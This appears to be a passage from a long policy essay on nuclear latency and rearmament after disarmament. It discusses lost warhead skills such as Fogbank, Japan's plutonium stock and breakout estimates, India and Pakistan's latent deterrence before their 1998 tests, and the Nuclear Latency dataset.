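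A government in a hurry could have moved faster by spending more, accepting looser safety rules and perhaps testing a weapon. But many people who had worked on the Cold War arsenal were still employed, which gave the Los Alamos staff an advantage that would fade in a disarmed world. One of the experts Ford interviewed said that restarting after ten years had been possible but really hard, and questioned whether it could be done after 20 or 50.

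### Simple weapons are easier to recover

An opposing view is that rebuilding gets easier with time, because computers and machine tools improve and records accumulate. The designers of the 1940s made working bombs with calculating equipment that was crude by modern standards, and later programmes could buy machinery that the first ones had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that buying machinery was not enough. Iraq was very successful at buying equipment but still needed time to learn to operate it, and by its defeat in 1991 it had not solved all the problems of producing fissile material or designing a weapon.

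Fogbank offers some support for the optimists. In 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos were too limited to show that a substitute material would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give the laboratory more confidence in the substitute, which it expected to certify by the end of 2009. If engineers can calculate whether a new material will work, they have less need to recover the old one.

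The disagreement narrows once it is clear which type of weapon a state wants to rebuild. American warheads are small and light for their explosive power, so that one missile can carry several. Some of the experts Ford interviewed thought that people who had never built or tested such warheads might hardly be able to reproduce them quickly. One asked whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22, an advanced American fighter aircraft, or "just a biplane". MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Better computers and machine tools should make that even easier.

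A state could therefore plan to build simple weapons first and better ones later. Simple weapons like the bombs of 1945 are too large for modern missiles, so aircraft would probably have to carry them. They could threaten cities, but they would be less suited to destroying a rival's buried factories, which takes accuracy that is easier to achieve with small warheads.

To get around this, Ford suggests designing a warhead before disarmament that less experienced people could reassemble later. The idea has some precedent. In 1999 a panel advising the US government called for designs that were sturdier and easier to manufacture than the Cold War ones. But governments would then be developing new nuclear weapons, and perhaps testing them, as a step towards abolishing them.

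### Keeping the staff and the budget

American weapons designers told Ford that they learn their craft much as apprentices do, by working beside people who already know it. They thought a country could rebuild almost any machine if it spent enough, but might never recover lost skills. By the late 1990s, a third of the scientists and engineers in the weapons complex were over 50, compared with a fifth in the whole American economy. About 60% of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65 and would be past 65 within fifteen years.

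Recruiting successors is hard when the work seems unimportant. During the Cold War, designers believed their work might decide the fate of the world. Afterwards the laboratories struggled to attract and keep good people, even though the country still had thousands of warheads. According to a study of one plant's closure, "Knowledge walks out the door, and the best leave first." A disarmed country would have to persuade talented engineers to spend their careers maintaining the ability to make weapons without making any.

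A government would also have to keep paying for the plants. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered large cuts in the arsenal, which halved the rate of weapons production. A study the next year found that this had little effect on the size or cost of the weapons complex, because most of the costs were fixed. Even with no production, the complex would need buildings, guards, maintenance and staff. Peter Wilson, who helped to develop RAND's plan, expected that a successful ban would make governments lose interest in this spending.

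American experience supports him. The government required its Nevada test site to be ready to resume nuclear explosions within two years of an order, but Ford reports that this readiness had long been more theoretical than real. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warned that unstable programmes and a "perceived lack of mission importance" threatened the expertise needed to maintain existing warheads.

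In *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (2010), Ford suggested that dictatorships would probably find it easier than democracies to maintain their commitment. A dictator can order scientists to stay in their jobs, but cannot so easily ensure that they keep their skills or report problems honestly.

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment stretches out warhead production to keep its technicians busy. Even so, by 2005 its workforce had fallen to about a third of its Cold War peak, and the government promised £350 million a year for three years while the establishment sought 1,000 new scientists. American designers envied the slow production schedule, but it depends on Britain having warheads to maintain. A disarmed state would need permission to make components it did not intend to use. It could make a few pits a year and melt them down, but its rivals would have to trust that it had done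 so.

Some designers could instead work for the inspectors. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 proposed that an international authority do research on atomic explosives, because an authority that fell behind might fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. The designers best able to rebuild an arsenal are also the most likely to notice someone else doing so. This work would keep their theoretical knowledge current, but it would not give machinists practice in shaping plutonium.

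### Practising without causing alarm

Making components would preserve only part of the capability. Crews would also have to rehearse rebuilding the arsenal. Outsiders can easily mistake such drills for a breakout, and the drills would be most alarming in a crisis, when a government would most want to know whether its plan worked.

How alarming a drill is depends partly on how common drills are. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of actually starting to rebuild, or about one attempt a century. If it holds four drills a year, inspectors will see 400 drills for each real attempt, so any burst of activity has about a 1 in 400 chance of being real. If it holds one drill every five years, they will see only 20 drills for each real attempt, and the chance rises to about 1 in 21.

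Frequent drills would frighten rivals less than rare ones, but they would offer better cover for cheating. A government planning a breakout could begin on the first day of a scheduled ten-day drill. Its rivals might not become suspicious until the drill failed to end, which would extend its head start by up to ten days.

A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring notice of every drill, admitting observers and forbidding drills during a crisis. It could also let crews rehearse each step separately but never the whole sequence. Each of these rules would reduce readiness somewhat. Crews who had practised only the separate steps might make mistakes when they joined them, and a ban during crises would stop practice when governments valued it most.

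Ford saw a vicious circle. States that doubted the inspections would insist on more elaborate preparations as insurance, which would make the inspections harder and give everyone more reason for doubt.

### Accidents in a hurried rebuild

Blair expected crews to make more mistakes after years of inactivity, and a 2007 incident suggests his concern was reasonable. A US Air Force bomber flew across part of the United States for several hours carrying nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and nobody involved knew the warheads were real. An Air Force investigation traced the mistake to "a diminished focus on the nuclear mission" since the end of the Cold War. People rebuilding an arsenal decades after the last warhead was dismantled would have even less experience than the Air Force did in 2007, when it still had nuclear weapons in service.

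They would also be working against a deadline. The Fogbank plant opened late partly because of a dispute over safety rules. NNSA decided well into the project that stricter rules applied, and the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. A government that feared being second in a reconstitution race would be tempted to skip such work. Designers might also leave safety features out of the warhead to make it faster to assemble, a trade-off that Ford thought planners would have to consider. If an assembly plant then had an accidental explosion during a crisis, the government might mistake it for sabotage and retaliate.

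### Misjudging who would finish first

Dormant arsenals would all decay, but probably at different rates. Michael Mazarr, who wanted states to keep their weapons in parts, called such long-term differences "a rather easy problem to solve", because an advantage of a few hundred weapons would not allow either side to disarm the other. Ford was not reassured, because a few hundred weapons could make a great difference to some countries. Decay could also slow rebuilding. If two states each expect to rebuild in 30 days, but one has lost the ability to make a material like Fogbank and needs another year, its rival will have the only nuclear weapons for about a year.

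Governments might not know about such a gap. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) studies the American weapons complex partly because other nuclear-armed states do not provide as much detail. Any foreign government could read GAO's account of the Fogbank failure, but American officials have no comparable audit of a Russian or Chinese plant, so they may overestimate how well those plants would perform.

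A state can also misjudge its own capability, as NNSA did when it assumed that it could still make Fogbank. Suppose State A believes it can rebuild in 30 days but needs 300, while State B can do it in 30. State A may start a race because it expects to keep up, and State B, which believes A's figure, may start one because it fears being second. A race would be less likely if both knew the truth, because A would have good reason to avoid one and B would have less to fear. If a race does start, A will spend about nine months without weapons while B has them.

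A government that discovered its dormant capability had deteriorated would have good reason to hide the decay, since its deterrent depends on what others think it can do. It might hold impressive drills to conceal that it could no longer carry out a necessary process.

### Decay as a slow road to abolition

Some supporters of disarmament welcome the decay of a dormant capability. Ford describes their hope as a kind of "stealth disarmament", in which the nuclear powers accept abolition because they think they can reverse it, and later find that they have forgotten how.

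Ritchie treats forgetting as something governments could do deliberately. In his account, a weapons complex is a system of people, plants, institutions and shared beliefs that lasts only as long as governments fund it, recruit for it and justify it. Disarmament means "unmaking" that system, including the beliefs that make nuclear weapons seem valuable. Like Ford, he accepts that no disarmament is truly irreversible, so the aim is to make rebuilding slower and harder and to reduce the desire to try.

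Decay will lead towards abolition only if the states lose their abilities at a similar pace and can see one another doing so. Governments that wanted abolition could show inspectors their staff lists, the ages of their remaining experts, their budgets and the date on which each process last ran, little of which would help an attacker choose targets. Governments that wanted to keep a virtual arsenal indefinitely would have to hide and repair their lapses. Much therefore depends on whether the states have agreed in advance to close their dormant plants, as Müller proposed, or mean to rely on them permanently. If they have agreed to close them, the failure to replace a retiring designer is evidence of compliance, but otherwise it is a weakness that the government will try to conceal.

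Even if warhead design skills died out openly and at a similar pace in every country, those that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for power stations would still be able to make fissile material, because their civil work would keep them in practice. Ritchie notes that a country with a mature civil nuclear industry will always be better placed to reverse disarmament than one without. Limits on civil plants would narrow the difference, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. After fifty years without weapons work, a former nuclear power might have little advantage over a country such as Japan, which has never built a bomb.

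## How latency worked in Japan and in South Asia

Japan has never built a nuclear weapon, but for decades it has had the material and industry to do so, under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. India and Pakistan faced each other with latent nuclear capability from the 1980s until both tested weapons in May 1998, and they came close to war at least twice in that time. These cases are the nearest historical parallels to the disarmed world Schell imagined, though neither resembles it closely.

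### Japan's plutonium

Japan owns far more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives a total of about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, of which only about 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8, because Japanese power companies had paid plants there to reprocess their spent fuel. Germany, which also once used plutonium fuel on a large scale, reported 0.0 tonnes on its soil at the end of 2024.

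The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, which allows for losses in manufacture. At that rate, Japan's whole plutonium stock would be enough for about 5,500 warheads, the number given in *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, which would have to hand it over first. The stock in Japan would be enough for about 1,240.

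Almost all of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium oxide, either as finished reactor fuel or as powder for making it, so technicians would have to separate the two chemically to make a weapon. The plutonium is also poor bomb material, because only about 67% of it consists of isotopes that fission readily, while weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons, and the neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state could still make a working weapon from such plutonium, though less easily.

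A plant at Rokkasho, in Aomori prefecture in northern Japan, is supposed to separate more plutonium. Jiji Press, in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), reported that construction began in 1993 and was due to end in 1997, but the operator has postponed completion 27 times. Equipment failed, including a furnace that melts radioactive waste into glass, and then the 2011 Fukushima accident led to stricter safety rules. The deadline is now the end of March 2027, but Aomori's governor says completion "will definitely be delayed" again.

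If the plant opens, the stock will probably grow. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the operator plans to separate 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*, a paper on the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's website about changes to the reprocessing plan, forecasts that the stock will dip to 43.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027 and rise to 45.0 tonnes a year later. The four reactors licensed to burn plutonium fuel could use about 2.1 tonnes a year in total. Unless more reactors join them, an output of 3.2 tonnes would add 1.1 tonnes a year to a stock that Japan promised in 2018 to reduce.

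All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA inspection. In June 2026 the agency concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful use during 2025, and that it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Inspectors compare the operators' records with measurements, and the two never match exactly. In 2025, when the reprocessing plants recovered no plutonium, their accounts were 3.2 kilograms short. In 2003 Japan admitted that it could not account for 206 kilograms at an older plant at Tokai after some 25 years of operation, and later cut the figure to 59. If measurements at Rokkasho were off by 1% in a year when it separated 3.2 tonnes, the error would be 32 kilograms, enough for four bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence on site.

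### Estimates of how long a Japanese bomb would take

Published estimates run from weeks to years, mainly because they measure different jobs.

| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA planning figure for mixed plutonium and uranium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | Every plant needed is already built and tested; covers only turning the material into metal parts for a bomb |
| Joe Biden, then US vice-president, in 2016 | "Virtually overnight" | He gave no assumptions |
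| NBC News in 2014, citing "some estimates" | Six months | Japan uses material and technology it already has |
| Internal Japanese government report of 2006, disclosed by the Sankei newspaper | At least 3 to 5 years | Japan wants a small warhead and first makes better plutonium; it needs several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen |

The IAEA uses its figure to decide how often inspectors should visit, so it assumes that a state has already done everything else in secret. Biden was recalling how he had warned China's leader, Xi Jinping, about what might follow if China did not restrain North Korea, so he had a reason to make the time sound short. The Sankei report describes the weapon Japan would want, one small enough for a missile.

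Japan could also try uranium. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes an enrichment plant at Rokkasho with seven production lines of 150,000 units a year, only one of them running in early 2026. Making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. If engineers rearranged one line to enrich that far, it could then do the work for a first bomb in about two weeks. The rearrangement would take longer, and inspectors would very probably notice it.

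Even the longest of these estimates covers only the time needed to build a warhead. A force that could survive a Chinese or Russian attack would also need missiles, submarines, a command system and some form of testing. A rival that believed Japan could arm "overnight" might strike or arm far too early, while the Japanese government might know that it was years from having a deterrent.

### The principles and the American promise

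China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Eisaku Sato, who became Japan's prime minister a few weeks later, told the American ambassador that if other countries had nuclear weapons it was only common sense to have them too. In January 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would protect Japan. In December 1967 Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Sato presented the principles in 1968 alongside reliance on the American deterrent. The Diet, Japan's parliament, endorsed them in 1971, but they are a policy, not a statute.

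While Sato was promising not to make nuclear weapons, his cabinet's intelligence office had a small group of scholars secretly study whether Japan should. They reported in two parts, in 1968 and 1970. They thought Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but advised against it because Japan's crowded cities would be extremely vulnerable in a nuclear exchange, a full force would cost too much, and the attempt would alarm neighbouring countries and isolate Japan diplomatically. The Asahi newspaper disclosed the study in 1994.

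A Foreign Ministry paper of September 1969 recommended, in the Global Times translation, taking care "to maintain always and not to restrict the economic and technological potential" to make nuclear weapons. The article calls this an undeclared fourth principle. The ministry wrote the paper while Japan was deciding whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and feared that the treaty would hamper its nuclear industry. This one planning paper is good evidence that some officials wanted the option of building nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence of what later governments were doing with their plutonium.

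North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, put the American promise to defend Japan under strain. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the next day that Japan's non-nuclear principles would not change, but his foreign minister, Taro Aso, and the ruling party's policy chief, Shoichi Nakagawa, said that Japan should be free to debate whether to acquire nuclear weapons. On 18 October the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, came to Tokyo and said that the United States would meet the "full range" of its commitments to Japan, stressing the phrase. Aso told her that Japan had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons.

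Rice's visit probably did not prevent a Japanese bomb, because Abe had already ruled out a change in policy before she left Washington, though the visit is often cited as proof that reassurance works. It showed how quickly an ally capable of building a bomb can obtain a public promise of protection by letting its ministers discuss building one.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Sanae Takaichi, who had long wanted to relax Japan's ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country, became prime minister in October 2025. In a parliamentary debate the next month, Tetsuo Saito, whose Komeito party had just left the ruling coalition, urged her to drop the idea, Jiji reported in *Japan may consider review of 3 nonnuclear principles*, a story carried by Qazinform. Her government planned to rewrite Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026, and one of them mentions the nonnuclear principles,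 which include the ban.

In June 2026 her new coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban on entry. According to Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), a party source told the Mainichi newspaper that the prime minister's office had asked the party to go further than the ruling Liberal Democrats could. The Mainichi attributed the timing to a nuclear cruise missile that the United States is developing for submarines and expects to deploy after 2032. Those submarines might call at the American base in Yokosuka.

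Takaichi told parliament on 14 October that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the documents would word them, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). According to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a Jiji report, by November the government was considering a compromise that would keep the principles but allow an exception for emergencies. The exception would build on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister under a different party. Okada said that if Japan's security depended on letting an American ship with nuclear weapons make a temporary port call, the government of the day would have to decide, stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public.

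Later that month Kyodo News reported that the draft contained such an exception, according to Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (2026). The government was also considering removing a mention of the principles from its arms export rules. In a Japan Times story relayed by UA.News, *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*, a former Liberal Democratic minister objected that the mention had never blocked an export and that deleting it would cause needless trouble at home and abroad. The cabinet had not made a final decision when these reports appeared.

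Chinese state media treat the change as a first step to a Japanese bomb. Lu (2026), in the Xinhua column *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, calls it the path "of lowest cost and least resistance for the country to go nuclear". Lu also points out that the entry ban was never absolute, since Japan secretly agreed during the Cold War to let American ships carrying nuclear weapons use its ports under certain conditions. This makes Lu's alarm somewhat less convincing, because Japan had a looser version of the ban for years and did not build nuclear weapons.

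The proposed exception concerns American weapons under American control, so it would not shorten the time Japan needs to make its own. Its supporters say it would make the American promise more believable and so reduce the need for a Japanese weapon. Lu warns that amending one principle may make it politically easier to amend the other two, and reports that people close to Takaichi have already said that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

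### Whether Japan hedges on purpose

Ariel Levite considered Japan the leading example of hedging. Vipin Narang classed it as an "insurance hedger", a state that reduces the time it would need to build a bomb in case an ally abandons it. Some Japanese politicians have acknowledged hedging. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the former defence minister Shigeru Ishiba, who became prime minister in 2024, defended keeping nuclear power stations partly because they would let Japan make a warhead fairly quickly. He called this a "tacit nuclear deterrent", but added that he did not think Japan should have nuclear weapons.

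The fuel programme is also hard to justify commercially. Uranium has stayed cheap enough that plutonium fuel costs more than ordinary uranium fuel, and Japan's plan to burn plutonium in fast reactors has largely failed. Critics ask why Japan would spend more than thirty years on the Rokkasho plant to get expensive fuel.

Local politics explains much of why Japan has kept the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Aomori accepted other regions' spent fuel on the understanding that Rokkasho would reprocess it, and a 1998 agreement lets the prefecture demand the fuel's removal if the project fails. Power stations would then have to take back fuel they have little room for. The prefectures that host the power stations also want the fuel gone. In June 2026, Kansai Electric promised Fukui Prefecture in a progress report, *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026), that it would keep moving spent fuel out of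 the prefecture, and repeated that Rokkasho would open on schedule. Even a government with no interest in weapons would find it very awkward to cancel the plant.

Rokkasho's record also fits badly with a determined effort to keep a weapons option. Japan already has 9.9 tonnes of plutonium at home, more than any first arsenal would need, so extra tonnes add almost nothing to the option. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2011 that a Japanese government that wanted a bomb would struggle to get one, because so many bodies, including regulators, power companies and prefectures, can block decisions on nuclear policy. The plant's 27 delays, despite support from successive governments, are some evidence for his view.

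Most likely, Japan built its nuclear industry for energy, some officials valued the military option from the start, and no government has seen a reason to give it up. Narang counts work on weapon design as one sign of a hard hedger, and the public record shows no recent work of that kind in Japan. The distinction matters less to Japan's neighbours, since the option exists either way.

### India and Pakistan up to 1990

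India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It then held off building weapons for years. Morarji Desai, prime minister from 1977 to 1979, opposed nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi approved new tests in the early 1980s but called them off almost at once. Her son Rajiv authorised work on actual weapons around 1989.

Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after India had defeated it and helped its eastern half become Bangladesh. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a centrifuge company, brought home designs and a list of suppliers, and built an enrichment plant at Kahuta. By the mid-1980s the plant could make weapons-grade uranium. In March 1987 Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, told *Time* magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished.

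American law helped keep Pakistan at that point. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, but the Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The president could do so as long as the device was unassembled. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, George H. W. Bush declined to make the certification. Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, acknowledged in 1992 that the country had the components for at least one weapon.

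Indian planners considered bombing Pakistan's plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s, after Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor, but Pakistan could have responded by bombing Indian reactors, including those near Bombay, and spreading radioactive material over the city. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January.

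Those lists are relevant to the conflict between inspection and protection, because each government tells its enemy where potential targets are. But each government chooses what to include, nobody inspects the sites, and early reports suggested that both had left some out. The lists are therefore not a precedent for the full disclosure that a treaty on virtual arsenals would require.

### Hagerty's argument about 1990

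Devin Hagerty, an American political scientist, made the main case that these unassembled weapons kept the peace, first in the article *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (1995), then in the book *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* (1998). Around the same time, George Perkovich proposed that India and Pakistan deliberately keep the arrangement, which he called "non-weaponized deterrence".

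The crisis grew out of a revolt against Indian rule in Kashmir, a region both countries claim. The revolt spread rapidly in January 1990, and Pakistan armed and trained many of the rebels. India sent in more troops, and both armies had large forces near the border after recent exercises. In April the Indian prime minister, V. P. Singh, told Indians to be psychologically prepared for war. In May President Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. Gates told the Pakistanis that American war games showed Pakistan losing in every case. Within weeks India had pulled back some of its tanks, and the tension eased.

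In 1965, after Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir, India invaded Pakistan. In 1990 the revolt in Kashmir was larger and Indian politicians were calling for attacks on the rebels' training camps, but India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. Hagerty attributed the difference largely to nuclear fear. Each government believed that the other could assemble at least a few bombs, and neither could be confident of destroying all of them first. On this view, a reasonable chance that one bomb would reach one city is enough for deterrence, even without a declared arsenal or published doctrine. The idea comes from McGeorge Bundy, a former adviser to President Kennedy, who called it existential deterrence.

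His evidence is circumstantial, which is hard to avoid when both governments denied having weapons. India had other reasons for restraint. Revolts in Kashmir and Punjab tied down hundreds of thousands of its soldiers, Singh led a weak minority government, and Gates offered both sides a dignified way out. India and Pakistan had also fought no war between 1971 and the early 1980s, when Pakistan had no bomb.

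Participants disagreed about whether the 1990 crisis had a nuclear dimension. In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that Pakistan had assembled weapons and prepared aircraft to carry them, and he quoted a senior CIA official who considered it the most dangerous nuclear situation of his career. Robert Oakley and William Clark, the American ambassadors to Pakistan and India during the crisis, said at a Stimson Center meeting the following year that they had seen no evidence of this. If Hersh was right, Pakistan's arsenal was no longer latent at the height of the crisis, and 1990 is an early example of the rush to rebuild that Schelling feared, stopped by an outside power. If the ambassadors were right, Hagerty still has to show that people who saw no nuclear preparations feared nuclear war.

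Gaurav Kampani interviewed Indian officials and officers for a 2014 article and found that India could not reliably have delivered a nuclear weapon until the mid-1990s, because secrecy had kept the scientists and the air force from working together. Hagerty's argument could still hold, since deterrence depends on what the opponent believes and Pakistan may have believed that India was ready. But India's case, like the estimates for Japan, shows that a latent state's reputation can differ greatly from its real ability.

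S. Paul Kapur, another political scientist, argued instead that nuclear capability made Pakistan bolder, because Pakistan could support the revolt in Kashmir while expecting India to hesitate before invading. On this view, the restraint that Hagerty counts as a success was part of what Pakistan gained from its nuclear capability. Waltz's aggressor, who keeps captured territory once both sides have rebuilt their arsenals, benefits from the same kind of restraint.

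### Why both states tested

India had no treaty or similar agreement that allowed it to stay latent, and by the mid-1990s it saw other countries closing off that option. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, with no place for a sixth recognised nuclear power. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996 and could enter into force only if India, among others, ratified it. Indian officials feared that they would soon have to give up testing permanently, with only the 1974 explosion to rely on.

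Scientists in India's weapons programme had been asking for tests for years. Prime Minister Narasimha Rao prepared one in 1995, but American satellites detected the work and Washington persuaded him not to go ahead. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party then won the March 1998 election on a promise to make India a nuclear weapons state. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, ordered tests within weeks of taking office. The crews worked mostly at night to avoid the satellites, and the first explosions, on 11 May, surprised the CIA.

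Vajpayee explained the tests to President Clinton by citing China, an armed neighbour that had fought India in 1962 and helped Pakistan build its bomb. The tests were also very popular at home. Müller's prediction about the people who maintain a dormant arsenal fits the Indian scientists well, though they got what they wanted only from a party that already agreed with them.

Pakistan tested on 28 May, 17 days after India. It had dug its test tunnels nearly two decades earlier. Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif repeatedly and offered aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not test, but he did not promise to defend it with American weapons. The public and the army were pressing Sharif hard to test. Without a test, Pakistan would have faced India's proven weapons with only a claim to have its own.

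Schell's second premise, that rivals would answer rearmament in kind, held up better in those 17 days than Kay's examples of reluctant governments might suggest. The violation was public, the rival was ready, and nobody disputed the evidence. But Schell's conclusion, that a government expecting such a response would not rearm, did not hold. India's leaders had good reason to expect a Pakistani test, and they went ahead anyway because they wanted status, domestic approval and a counter to China, which a Pakistani bomb would not take away.

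The tests did not lead either country to put its weapons on alert, and for years afterwards most analysts believed that both stored their warheads apart from their missiles. The declared weapons were no better at preventing limited war than the undeclared ones had been. In 1999, within a year of the tests, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil and started a war that killed more than a thousand people.

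### Comparing the two cases

| | Japan | India and Pakistan before 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | The United States promises to protect it with nuclear weapons | Neither had a nuclear protector; Pakistan had American aid until 1990 and Chinese technical help |
| Rivalry | Its main rivals, China, Russia and North Korea, all have nuclear weapons | Each was latent toward the other, but India also faced an armed China |
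| Inspection | The IAEA inspects all nuclear material | The IAEA saw some imported reactors and none of the weapons work |
| Domestic politics | Open debate, strong public feeling against the bomb, many bodies able to block a decision | A few leaders and scientists decided in secret, and the public welcomed the tests |

If every nuclear power became latent, the biggest change for Japan would be losing the protection of deployed American weapons. Japan has always had this protection, and its politicians have talked most openly about building a bomb when they doubted American protection. Its long abstention is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the United States had only weapon parts in storage. Perkovich and Acton worried about the same uncertainty for allies in general.

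Japan is better evidence about inspection. It shows that a state can hold tonnes of separated plutonium under full IAEA supervision for decades while inspectors report every year that no significant amount is missing. But the Chinese articles of 2026 appeared within months of a clean IAEA conclusion, and one of them based its warhead count on the plutonium total in Japan's own report. Japan's openness about its material let China estimate more exactly how many bombs Japan could build, but didn't make China less suspicious of its intentions. In a world of virtual arsenals, every former nuclear power would publish such figures, and its rivals would read them the same way.

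India and Pakistan come closer to the world Schell imagined, because each faced an enemy that could assemble nuclear weapons but had not declared them. They got through the crises of 1987 and 1990 without a war, which counts against the claim that dormant arsenals must lead quickly to disaster. However, the United States, a nuclear-armed outsider with no fear of either side, was able to send Gates. If the United States also had only a latent arsenal, and was perhaps a party to the crisis, someone else would have to mediate.

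India justified abandoning latency partly by pointing to China's nuclear weapons. Under universal latency, China would have no weapons either, so India would not have that excuse. But as soon as any great power rebuilt its arsenal, every state within range would have the same excuse.

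## What the data on latent states show

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which lists the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries built between 1939 and 2012. These plants can make fissile material, so the dataset makes it possible to compare all the countries with that ability. It includes 31 countries, among them Japan, India and Pakistan, and ten of the 31 went on to build nuclear weapons. Earlier estimates of how many countries could make a bomb ran from 34 to 69, partly because analysts had relied on indirect signs such as research reactors.

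### Building the dataset

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, political scientists at Texas A&M University, began with the 69 countries that had run at least one research reactor, reasoning that a country without one would almost certainly be unable to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other sources for enrichment and reprocessing plants in each country. They added a plant to the dataset if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They ruled out a country if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant, which eliminated 38 countries.

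Each entry in the dataset records a plant's size and method, the years it ran, and whether it had a military purpose, foreign help or international inspectors. The original version had 241 plants, and the release described in Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* has 253. About 60% of the original plants had military uses, and 21 of the 31 countries built at least one in secret. Any plant that is still secret would be missing, and Fuhrmann and Tkach mentioned Iran as a country that might have one.

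The plants range from laboratory benches to industrial complexes. In later work, Fuhrmann called a state partially latent if it had only laboratory plants, which produce fissile material in gram quantities, and fully latent if it had a pilot or commercial plant that could make enough for at least one bomb. In a review of Fuhrmann's 2024 book, Sverre Lodgaard reports that thirteen countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency and ten built weapons. These add up to 33 because Fuhrmann had by then found two more countries.

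### Two studies with nearly opposite answers

Fuhrmann and Tkach used the dataset to test whether latent states are challenged less often. They took every pair of states in every year from 1945 to 2000 and counted each direction separately, so India facing Pakistan in 1975 is one case and Pakistan facing India is another. For each case they recorded whether the potential challenger started a militarised dispute, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force. They counted any state with a working plant but no nuclear weapons as latent, so Yugoslavia, with its small laboratory, was treated the same as Japan.

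Fuhrmann and Tkach found that a latent state was nearly 40% less likely than a non-latent state to be the target of a dispute, with the other factors in their model held at their averages. Latent states also started 77% more disputes, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for which states had active weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their results preliminary and did not claim that latency caused the difference.

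In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) examined how latency relates to a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". On that basis, they predicted that the enrichment plants Iran kept under the 2015 nuclear agreement would be more likely to harm its economy and security than to help them.

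The two studies' findings are partly compatible. A latent state could face fewer military challenges but more sanctions and demands, because governments that are wary of fighting it can press it in other ways. The studies disagree about deterrence, however, and a likely reason is that averaging over all latent states mixes very different cases. If thirty states start with the same risk of attack, and latency lowers that risk by 20% for twenty that seem content without a bomb but raises it by 40% for ten that seem to be racing towards one, the average effect is zero. A small change in which states count as latent could then make the average positive or negative.

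Fuhrmann made a similar criticism of both studies, including his own. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book, he wrote that neither had identified the conditions under which latency deters, so neither may have been a fair test. Adding weapons programmes to the 2015 model separated their effect from that of latency, but it did not solve this problem because the model still estimated a single average effect of latency for restrained and racing states.

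### American rewards and American pressure

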